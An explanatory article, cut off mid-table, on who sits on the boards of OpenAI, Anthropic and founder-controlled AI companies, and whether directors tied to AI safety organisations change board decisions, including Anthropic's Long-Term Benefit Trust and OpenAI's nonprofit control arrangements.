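# Who sits on the boards of AI companies, and whether directors from AI safety organisations change what boards do

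## What a company board does, and which directors count as tied to AI safety

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company, including the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both at times given board seats to people from AI safety organisations, which study, or fund others to study, how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People disagree about whether those directors made any difference. The disagreement became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. It returned in September 2026, when the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

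### What directors decide, and for whom

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-review study of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, list the matters that reach the board of a typical startup: hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay and the budget, and strategic choices such as selling the company. Executives do the rest, which is most of the company's work. Directors act by vote, so a single director can argue and ask questions but cannot order anything. Boards also delegate work to committees, and listed American companies have one each for audit, pay and nominations. By default, executives handle the training of a new AI model and choose its release date, unless the directors or the company's own rules bring these matters to the board.

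Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interests above their own. Those interests depend on the kind of organisation.

In an ordinary company the shareholders come first, at least in practice. Anthropic explains why in its announcement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake. Shareholders elect directors and can remove them, only shareholders can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Lawyers have long argued over whether directors may also pursue the interests of customers or the public. Anthropic doesn't take a side, because these mechanisms push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests either way. Startup investors have more direct influence, since they usually take some of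 the board seats themselves.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission, and the state's attorney general is the main outside enforcer of those duties. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and under the rules that Fan and Nguyen quote, its principal beneficiary was humanity, not its investors. Directors of a nonprofit don't depend on investors' votes, but they also have no constituency to answer to. Fan and Nguyen list the lack of clear outside accountability among the weaknesses of the board that dismissed Altman.

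The public benefit corporation falls between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Fan and Nguyen point out that the statute assigns no weights to these, so the board decides how to balance them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it acknowledges in its announcement that directors may weigh the public interest but nobody who represents the public can hold them to it. A director who votes to delay a model for safety reasons therefore has a stronger legal basis for doing so than a director of an ordinary company would, but can lose the seat just as easily.

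OpenAI now combines two of these forms. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, without weighing shareholders' financial interests. How far this binds them in practice depends on who decides which questions are about safety, since a release date can easily be treated as a commercial matter.

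### The case for a safety director

The usual argument for such directors starts from commercial pressure. Anthropic describes the problem as one of externalities, the harms that a deal causes to people who had no part in it. The general public can't bargain with a company over how it affects them, as customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic expects AI to affect the public on an unusual scale, before laws and norms have caught up. Executives who want to be first to market have little reason to take full account of these harms.

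Outsiders could in principle supply the missing pressure, but they see little of what happens inside the company. Fan and Nguyen observe that managers know more than their overseers, and that this gap widens when the technology's risks are poorly understood. Someone inside the company should therefore have the authority to object, know enough to object to the right things, and not stand to gain from moving quickly.

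Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, acted on this reasoning early. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes its grant of $30 million over three years. The grant bought no equity, but it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was to oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. The page also gives Open Philanthropy's test for the venture: "Has our partnership resulted in concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

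A director from an AI safety organisation may hold no shares and still have a reason to want the company to move fast, because the seat gives less influence over AI if the company falls behind. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation at the front of the field. It thought that if powerful AI came soon, OpenAI would be fairly likely to have much more say in the outcome than groups that work only on reducing risk. One of its questions for later review was whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups. Anthropic makes a similar argument about itself, that good safety research depends on building the most advanced models.

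Christiano's case for taking a board seat in 2026 relies less on leading the field. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, that joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by results they can verify. By that standard, having a respected director on the board does not itself count as a result.

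### Four kinds of tie

A safety-affiliated director is one who works for, founded, governs or funds an organisation devoted to AI safety research or policy. Safety affiliation is different from independence. An independent director is, at a minimum, not employed by the company, and stricter definitions also exclude people with financial ties to it. For example, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, has been an independent director of OpenAI since 2018 and has no known safety affiliation.

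The affiliation itself covers several quite different relationships, and they suggest different explanations for anything a board does.

Founders and employees of safety organisations have a livelihood and a reputation outside the AI company, which they can keep if they lose the board seat. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment. She had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy.

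People who only govern or advise a safety organisation may give it a few days a year and work mainly elsewhere. Tasha McCauley sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, but Fan and Nguyen describe her as chief executive of a city-modelling company.

When a funder also has a seat on the board, it is hard to separate the influence of its money from that of its director. If OpenAI had changed course after 2017, the $30 million would have been about as plausible an explanation as anything Karnofsky said in a meeting.

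Academic experts with no such tie bring only their expertise. The main example is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works largely on AI safety and robustness. If a committee led by Kolter stops a dangerous release, that is evidence for putting experts on boards, but little evidence about the effect of affiliation. Fan and Nguyen also distinguish expertise from affiliation. They want the law to require every AI startup to have a board committee of three independent safety experts, yet they treat several directors' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and counts AI risk among its causes, as a threat to independent judgement.

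McCauley and Kolter are hard to classify. McCauley served on an advisory board, which does not govern an organisation, so on a strict reading she falls outside the definition. Kolter was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a startup specialising in AI safety and security, when OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment. Gray Swan is a commercial company, whereas McCauley advised a policy research group. That difference is a reason, though not an overwhelming one, to class McCauley as affiliated and Kolter as an expert. Any finding that depends on how either of them is classified is too fragile to use.

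| Person | Seat | Dates | Tie to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Director, OpenAI | 2017 to 2021 | Funder: executive director of Open Philanthropy at appointment |
| Tasha McCauley | Director, OpenAI | 2018 to November 2023 | Adviser: Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Helen Toner | Director, OpenAI | September 2021 to November 2023 | Employee: Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
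| Paul Christiano | Director, OpenAI Foundation; non-voting observer, OpenAI Group | From September 2026 | Founder: Alignment Research Center |
| Zico Kolter | Director, OpenAI; since October 2025 OpenAI Foundation only, with observer status at OpenAI Group | From August 2024 | Safety expert: Carnegie Mellon University |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Director, Anthropic | Until May 2024 | Funder: worked at Open Philanthropy |
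| Paul Christiano | Trustee, Anthropic's Trust | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder: Alignment Research Center |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee, Anthropic's Trust | 2023 to December 2023 | None by this definition: chief executive of RAND, a broad policy institute |
| Zach Robinson | Trustee, Anthropic's Trust | 2023 to January 2026 | None by this definition: ran Effective Ventures US, later the Centre for Effective Altruism |
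| Kanika Bahl | Trustee, Anthropic's Trust | 2023 to January 2026 | None: chief executive of Evidence Action, a development nonprofit |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee and chair, Anthropic's Trust | From 2023 | None: chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. Fortune (2025) gives Karnofsky's term as 2017 to 2021, and OpenAI already listed him as a director in an early 2018 notice to its supporters. McCauley first appears in OpenAI's tax filing for 2018, and Fan and Nguyen could not establish the day she started. Muehlhauser's departure date comes from Anthropic's announcement of a new director, Jay Kreps, in which the company explained that Muehlhauser was leaving to focus on Open Philanthropy. The end dates of Bahl's and Robinson's terms come from Anthropic (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026)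 that Christiano joined the boards of both the company and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation's more exact announcement, he has a vote on the Foundation's board and a seat on its Safety and Security Committee, but attends the Group's board only as an observer.

The trustees elect directors but are not directors themselves, so they are one step further from any decision about a model. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano plainly meets the definition of safety affiliation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, concludes that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Judging by the list above, that was largely true from the beginning.

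The table also contains fewer independent examples of what a safety director does than it appears to, because the five directors who count as affiliated (Karnofsky, McCauley, Toner, Christiano and Muehlhauser) come close to being a single circle of people. Three of them worked at Open Philanthropy at some point, and Christiano was a technical adviser to it in 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then researchers at OpenAI, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

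### Five conditions

For a safety-affiliated director to change what a company does, five things have to go right.

1. The right people get the seats. Whoever fills a vacancy can pick someone who understands the risks, or someone agreeable.
2. They hold real powers. An observer can read the papers and speak, but a close vote will go ahead without them.
3. They know what is going on. Even a formal right to information has exceptions: Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, explain that the trustees may request whatever they reasonably need, but that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.
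4. They are willing to act. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors in October 2025 as people who largely defer to Altman, and directors like that would leave even a wide power unused.
5. Their decision survives. In November 2023 nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.

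The check fails if any one of these conditions is not met. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about a third of the time. In practice, the conditions affect one another. Directors who expect staff or investors to reverse their decisions have less reason to act, and an executive with a say over appointments can weaken every later condition.

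Willingness is especially hard to observe from outside. Christiano has continued to criticise the industry publicly since joining the board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of AI labs' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now". This shows that he is willing to speak out, but voting to hold back a model that colleagues want to ship is much harder.

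The conditions also limit what anyone can infer when a safety-affiliated director sat on a board for years and nothing visibly changed. The affiliation may have been useless, or the director may have lacked the votes or never seen the relevant document. The executives may also have dropped a plan because they knew the director would object, an effect the minutes would not show.

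## How directors are chosen at OpenAI and at companies controlled by their founders

OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so its sitting directors elect new ones. In practice, other people have had a lot of influence over who joined: first a funder, then Altman and the staff who wanted him back, and most recently two state attorneys general. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold enough votes to decide who joins the board.

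### A seat that came with a grant

After OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed the $30 million grant together with the board seat that Karnofsky took. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, the two best candidates for such a partnership. It hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable among AI researchers and bring OpenAI into contact with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy also funded.

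OpenAI at first emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though it expected new ones. It planned a short review every year and a fuller one after three years, when it would consider renewing its grant. It would then mainly ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk, and whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI to become one.

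Open Philanthropy had limited leverage over OpenAI, partly by choice. It was often reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget, because the recipient may end up accountable mainly to its funder. It was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other significant sources of money, which also meant that OpenAI could probably manage without the grant. The published terms include no right to keep the board seat once the payments stopped, or to name Karnofsky's successor.

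Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than $30 million for the seat. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, namely an endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman was speculating about motives, but Open Philanthropy itself expected the partnership to confer legitimacy on safety work, and some of that legitimacy probably passed to OpenAI. Anyone judging whether the seat was worth having should therefore count the help the deal gave OpenAI's reputation as a drawback, whatever Karnofsky achieved in the boardroom.

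### Election by the sitting directors

Tasha McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that she joined the board in November 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She recalled being "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit whose structure was meant to withstand pressure from investors. Why the board picked her is still unclear. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, found no source on when or how she joined. OpenAI's public lists of directors also conflicted. On one day in March 2019, a blog post named Shivon Zilis, previously an adviser, as a director, while the company's new homepage left her out and still listed Sue Yoon.

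OpenAI did announce Helen Toner's appointment publicly in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. Like him, she had worked at Open Philanthropy, so the board had someone with that background for most of the period from 2017 to November 2023. This is some evidence that a self-perpetuating board can keep a perspective after the original arrangement ends, at least while its directors get along.

In March 2023, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped down from OpenAI's board, citing the appearance of a conflict with Inflection AI, a competitor he had co-founded. He presented the departure as voluntary but was privately unhappy about it, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*. Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the same year, and the board shrank from nine members to six.

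Nobody replaced the directors who had left OpenAI's board. Willison writes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a short commentary on a New York Times report, that the directors had been fighting for over a year, notably about who should fill the empty seats. Semafor's sources said Altman had been trying to add directors. According to some press accounts, board members also disagreed over whether to appoint another AI safety specialist.

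Simple arithmetic helps to explain the deadlock. Three of the six remaining directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, did not. Electing anyone took four votes, so if each group held together, it could block the other's candidates. (There is no public record of how the directors voted on particular names, so this is an inference from who they were.)

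The vacancies also made it easier to dismiss Altman. Sutskever voted with the three outsiders in November, and four votes were a majority of six. On a board of nine they would have been one short, so the fight over appointments probably decided whether the board could act at all. Semafor suggested that Reid Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the dismissal had he stayed, but three new directors loyal to Altman would also have stopped it.

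### The board since November 2023

OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new "initial board" in the same message (Fortune, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. A second Fortune article (2023) described all three as safety-conscious. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

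OpenAI made its next appointments in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. It said the three newcomers, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, had experience leading global organisations and dealing with complicated regulation. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she had worried the new directors lacked the previous members' safety experience. OpenAI did not recruit a director for expertise in AI safety until it appointed Kolter in August 2024, almost nine months after the old board had gone.

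Two of the post-crisis directors have since left. Simo became an OpenAI executive in 2025, running its product and business side, and gave up that job in July 2026 because of illness, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026) reported. Summers resigned in November 2025, after a congressional committee published his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. These are the eleven current directors of the OpenAI Foundation:

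| Director | Joined | Background | Vote on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI startup Sierra | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Physician; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
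| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Machine learning professor; AI safety expert | No, observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investor | Yes |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Yes |
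| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, observer |

Eleven people, counting Summers and Simo, have joined OpenAI's board for the first time since the crisis of November 2023, and only Christiano has a safety affiliation. The board had no safety-affiliated director from that month until September 2026. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) gives the joining dates of Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone and Ogunlesi.

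The two bankers are the clearest case of choosing directors for a commercial purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement emphasised their philanthropy and their record of running global institutions through technological change. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Dina is probably right, because OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public the month before, though a company about to list also needs directors who understand finance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

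### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. OpenAI acknowledges that it made several changes as a result of its talks with the attorneys general.

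The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of share, Class N, and as long as it does, only its board can appoint directors of OpenAI Group. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any charter change that would remove this right. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, and the Group's own board decides whether any relationship or interest could compromise a director's judgement.

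These rules concern the Group more than the Foundation. For instance, the memorandum requires the Group to have a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, but sets no equivalent rule for choosing the directors of the Foundation, which appoints the Group's board. The published conditions name Kolter as the first chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, and bar whoever holds that post from the Group's board. They don't require any director, including later chairs of the committee, to know about AI safety.

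The attorneys general left most of the overlap between the boards in place. All nine directors of OpenAI Group also sit on the Foundation's board, which has two other members, Kolter and Christiano. Removing a Group director would normally take six of the Foundation board's eleven votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the Group's directors to vote with them.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since directors who attend only the Foundation's meetings could know much less about the business they are supposed to control. But the same people then have to switch between two sets of duties. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training on those duties from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked Ellen Aprill, a scholar of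 nonprofit law, about directors who serve on both boards. She was sceptical, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". According to KPBS (2025), OpenAI did not answer when the news site CalMatters asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence.

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to reduce the overlap slightly, by having a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. California's version of the requirement refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board, which suggests that someone would give up a seat at the Group. Nobody did, and OpenAI instead added Christiano from outside in September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline.

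*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the deal, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. The overlap between the two boards largely supports that description. Of the eight directors listed after the restructuring, seven (88%) served on both boards. If one of those seven had served on only one board, the share would have been 75%. After the three appointments of 2026, it is 82%.

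Under this arrangement, the two directors with backgrounds in AI safety, Kolter and Christiano, are the two who have no vote at the Group, the company that builds the models. Kolter's position follows from the attorneys general's conditions, and it has an advantage, because a director who serves only the Foundation has no duty to the Group's investors. But the Group's board approves the budgets and strategy that determine how much the company spends on safety work and how fast it tries to move, and Kolter and Christiano can only speak in those discussions.

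### Companies whose founders control the votes

OpenAI's directors could deadlock in 2023 because nobody held a majority. That cannot really happen at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with ten votes each, which give them just over half of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about three fifths of the votes at Meta through a similar arrangement. Shareholders at both companies formally elect the directors every year, but a candidate the founders support can hardly lose. Other investors regularly propose giving every share one vote, and the founders vote the proposals down.

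SpaceX is included here because in February 2026 it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. According to SpaceX's earlier filings with the US communications regulator, Musk held more than three quarters of its votes. He kept control when the company listed its shares later in 2026.

No director of Alphabet or Meta is publicly known to have a safety affiliation. Marc Andreessen, an investor and long-serving Meta director, published an essay in 2023 dismissing the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Musk, who sits on SpaceX's board, gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. If "funds" is read generously, he is SpaceX's safety-affiliated director. His affiliation does little to make the board a check, since he is also the executive it would have to restrain.

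These companies have mostly used advisers instead of safety directors. When xAI launched in 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. In 2024, Meta set up a group of technology executives and investors to advise it on AI and other technology. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up, but has no authority over the release of AI models. At Google DeepMind, internal councils of employees review safety questions. None of these people can vote to dismiss a chief executive, and management can ignore their advice without removing them.

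Google's 2019 council on AI ethics is an example of how little protection an advisory body has. Google announced the eight-member external council in late March and planned four meetings for that year. One member soon withdrew. More than two thousand employees then signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met. Management could abolish the council with a short statement, but to remove an elected director at a company with ordinary shareholders, it would need their votes.

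When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never made public. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year and left ethical oversight of DeepMind's work to a board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

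The founders were in a weak bargaining position by then, because they had already sold the company and DeepMind depended on Alphabet for money. Its accounts for 2019 showed a loss of £477 million, and Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders' best chance to obtain independent directors was before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

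## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors, and who can override it

Anthropic's founders raised the question of outside directors much earlier than DeepMind's did. In 2021 they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the terms of the company's first large funding round, with the right to start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, then turned the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust now has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. Others can limit or end that right in certain circumstances, but published accounts disagree about which ones.

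### From trustees to directors

The Trust can have up to five trustees, who may not own shares in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their own successors since, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit do. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call such self-appointed overseers "mission guardians". Trustees serve one-year terms, so they regularly decide whether to keep one another. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone, according to Morley and colleagues, but management cannot veto their choice.

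The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created for them during a funding round in 2023. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number was to rise in stages, from one director out of five to two and then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and the company promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and believed that young companies work best with few people to consult. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust's share has grown to four.

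Trustees don't tell their directors how to vote. Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions, and most directors to know that the Trust could replace them.

The Trust must receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The right to notice doesn't let the Trust veto these actions, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Most likely, the article treats the votes of the Trust's directors as the Trust's own. Trustees who dislike a plan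 can lobby those directors or replace them, and a majority of the board can then stop it. Whether they could do so in time depends on how much notice they get, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the stock market prospectus. They could not order Anthropic to delay a model, and it isn't clear that the directors they choose would get to vote on a delay. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing does show who can pause a release, but doubts whether that authority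 would last if Anthropic missed a revenue target.

If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public, although the Trust's stated purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity. The company and its investors are therefore best placed to enforce that purpose, but they may not want it enforced strictly.

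### Who the trustees have been

Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and the Trust has had no safety-affiliated member since. Bahl, Robinson and Shah remained. Shah had previously been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in effective altruism.

Later appointees brought other kinds of expertise. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee. Anthropic noted that Cuéllar had co-led the state's working group on advanced AI models. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christopher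 Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

In August 2026, about seven months after joining the Trust, Cuéllar left it to become an executive at Anthropic. A trustee who might later want a job at the company has something to gain from it, which trustees are not supposed to have. There is no evidence that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust mentions no waiting period before a trustee can join the company, though such a rule would be easy to write.

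That leaves Shah (still the chair), Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat empty. No later change is publicly known. Going by these dates, the Trust has had fewer than its full five members for nearly all the time since December 2023.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the Trust's membership before Stubbs joined, thought that foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented, but the risk of losing control of AI much less so. He made a partial exception for Bernanke, who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. The endorsement shows that Bernanke is concerned about the risk, but not that he has the technical knowledge to tell whether Anthropic is managing it well.

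Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October, describes the trustees as having "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The last three fields are easy to match to current trustees, but AI safety is much harder to match.

### The directors the Trust chose

The Trust's first known choice was Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data software company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. The table shows the board in late October 2026 and, according to loops, who elected each director before the listing.

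| Seat | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | President and co-founder | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders, meaning investors |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official in Trump's first term | The Trust, by inference |
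| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Empty | Jay Kreps until May 2026 | The Trust |

None of the Trust's four choices has a publicly known safety affiliation, which is striking because the Trust was set up to protect a safety mission and choosing directors is its main power. Anthropic's board has had no safety-affiliated director since Muehlhauser left. The trustees may have had good reasons. Someone who has run a large company may find it easier than a researcher would to stand up to a chief executive, and Narasimhan comes from an industry where regulators routinely refuse to approve products.

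Narasimhan and Liddell were the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. Neither is an AI researcher, unlike Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee.

The table's entry for Liddell is uncertain because Anthropic had not said who appointed him in February. When it announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the seven-member board. That requires a fourth appointee besides Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, and loops concludes by elimination that it was Liddell. Kingston first thought so too, but then accepted a suggestion from Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei. If so, Anthropic's president held one of the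 Trust's four seats, and the Trust's majority was much less independent than it sounded. Counting Liddell instead fits better with the structure after the listing, in which the founders' votes fill the three remaining seats, but this is still an inference.

### Four votes to three, or three to three

When all seven board seats are filled, the Trust's directors hold four, so they can outvote the other three only if all four agree. For example, if Anthropic's management asked the board to approve the release of a model that the Trust's directors considered unsafe, they could block it by four votes to three. If one of them voted with the other three to approve it, the release would go ahead by the same margin.

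That majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest. With six members left, the board would have split three to three on the same vote. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei was a director, so unless he had a conflict, the release would have gone ahead on his casting vote.

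The casting vote matters less when one of the Trust's directors makes the proposal. If one of them moved to halt a release that management had already scheduled, a tied vote would normally defeat the motion anyway. On a motion to dismiss Amodei, the conflict of interest would presumably remove his casting vote, but three votes out of six would still not be a majority. While the seat was empty, the Trust's directors needed a vote from a founder or Razavi to pass any motion.

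The Trust could have ended this situation by appointing someone, and loops wrote in October that it should. The seat was still empty in late October, five months after Kreps left, and there is no public sign that the Trust has filled it since. The vacancy did not result from shareholders overruling the Trust. Finding a suitable director takes time, especially one without conflicts of interest, because Anthropic sells to almost every industry. Even so, the trustees went without the majority they could have appointed during the months when Anthropic was settling its future structure.

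The tie-break rule comes from the pre-listing version of the certificate. Anthropic had to amend the certificate to create new share classes, and the amended version may no longer contain the rule.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its seven co-founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. It now has five classes of common stock:

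| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
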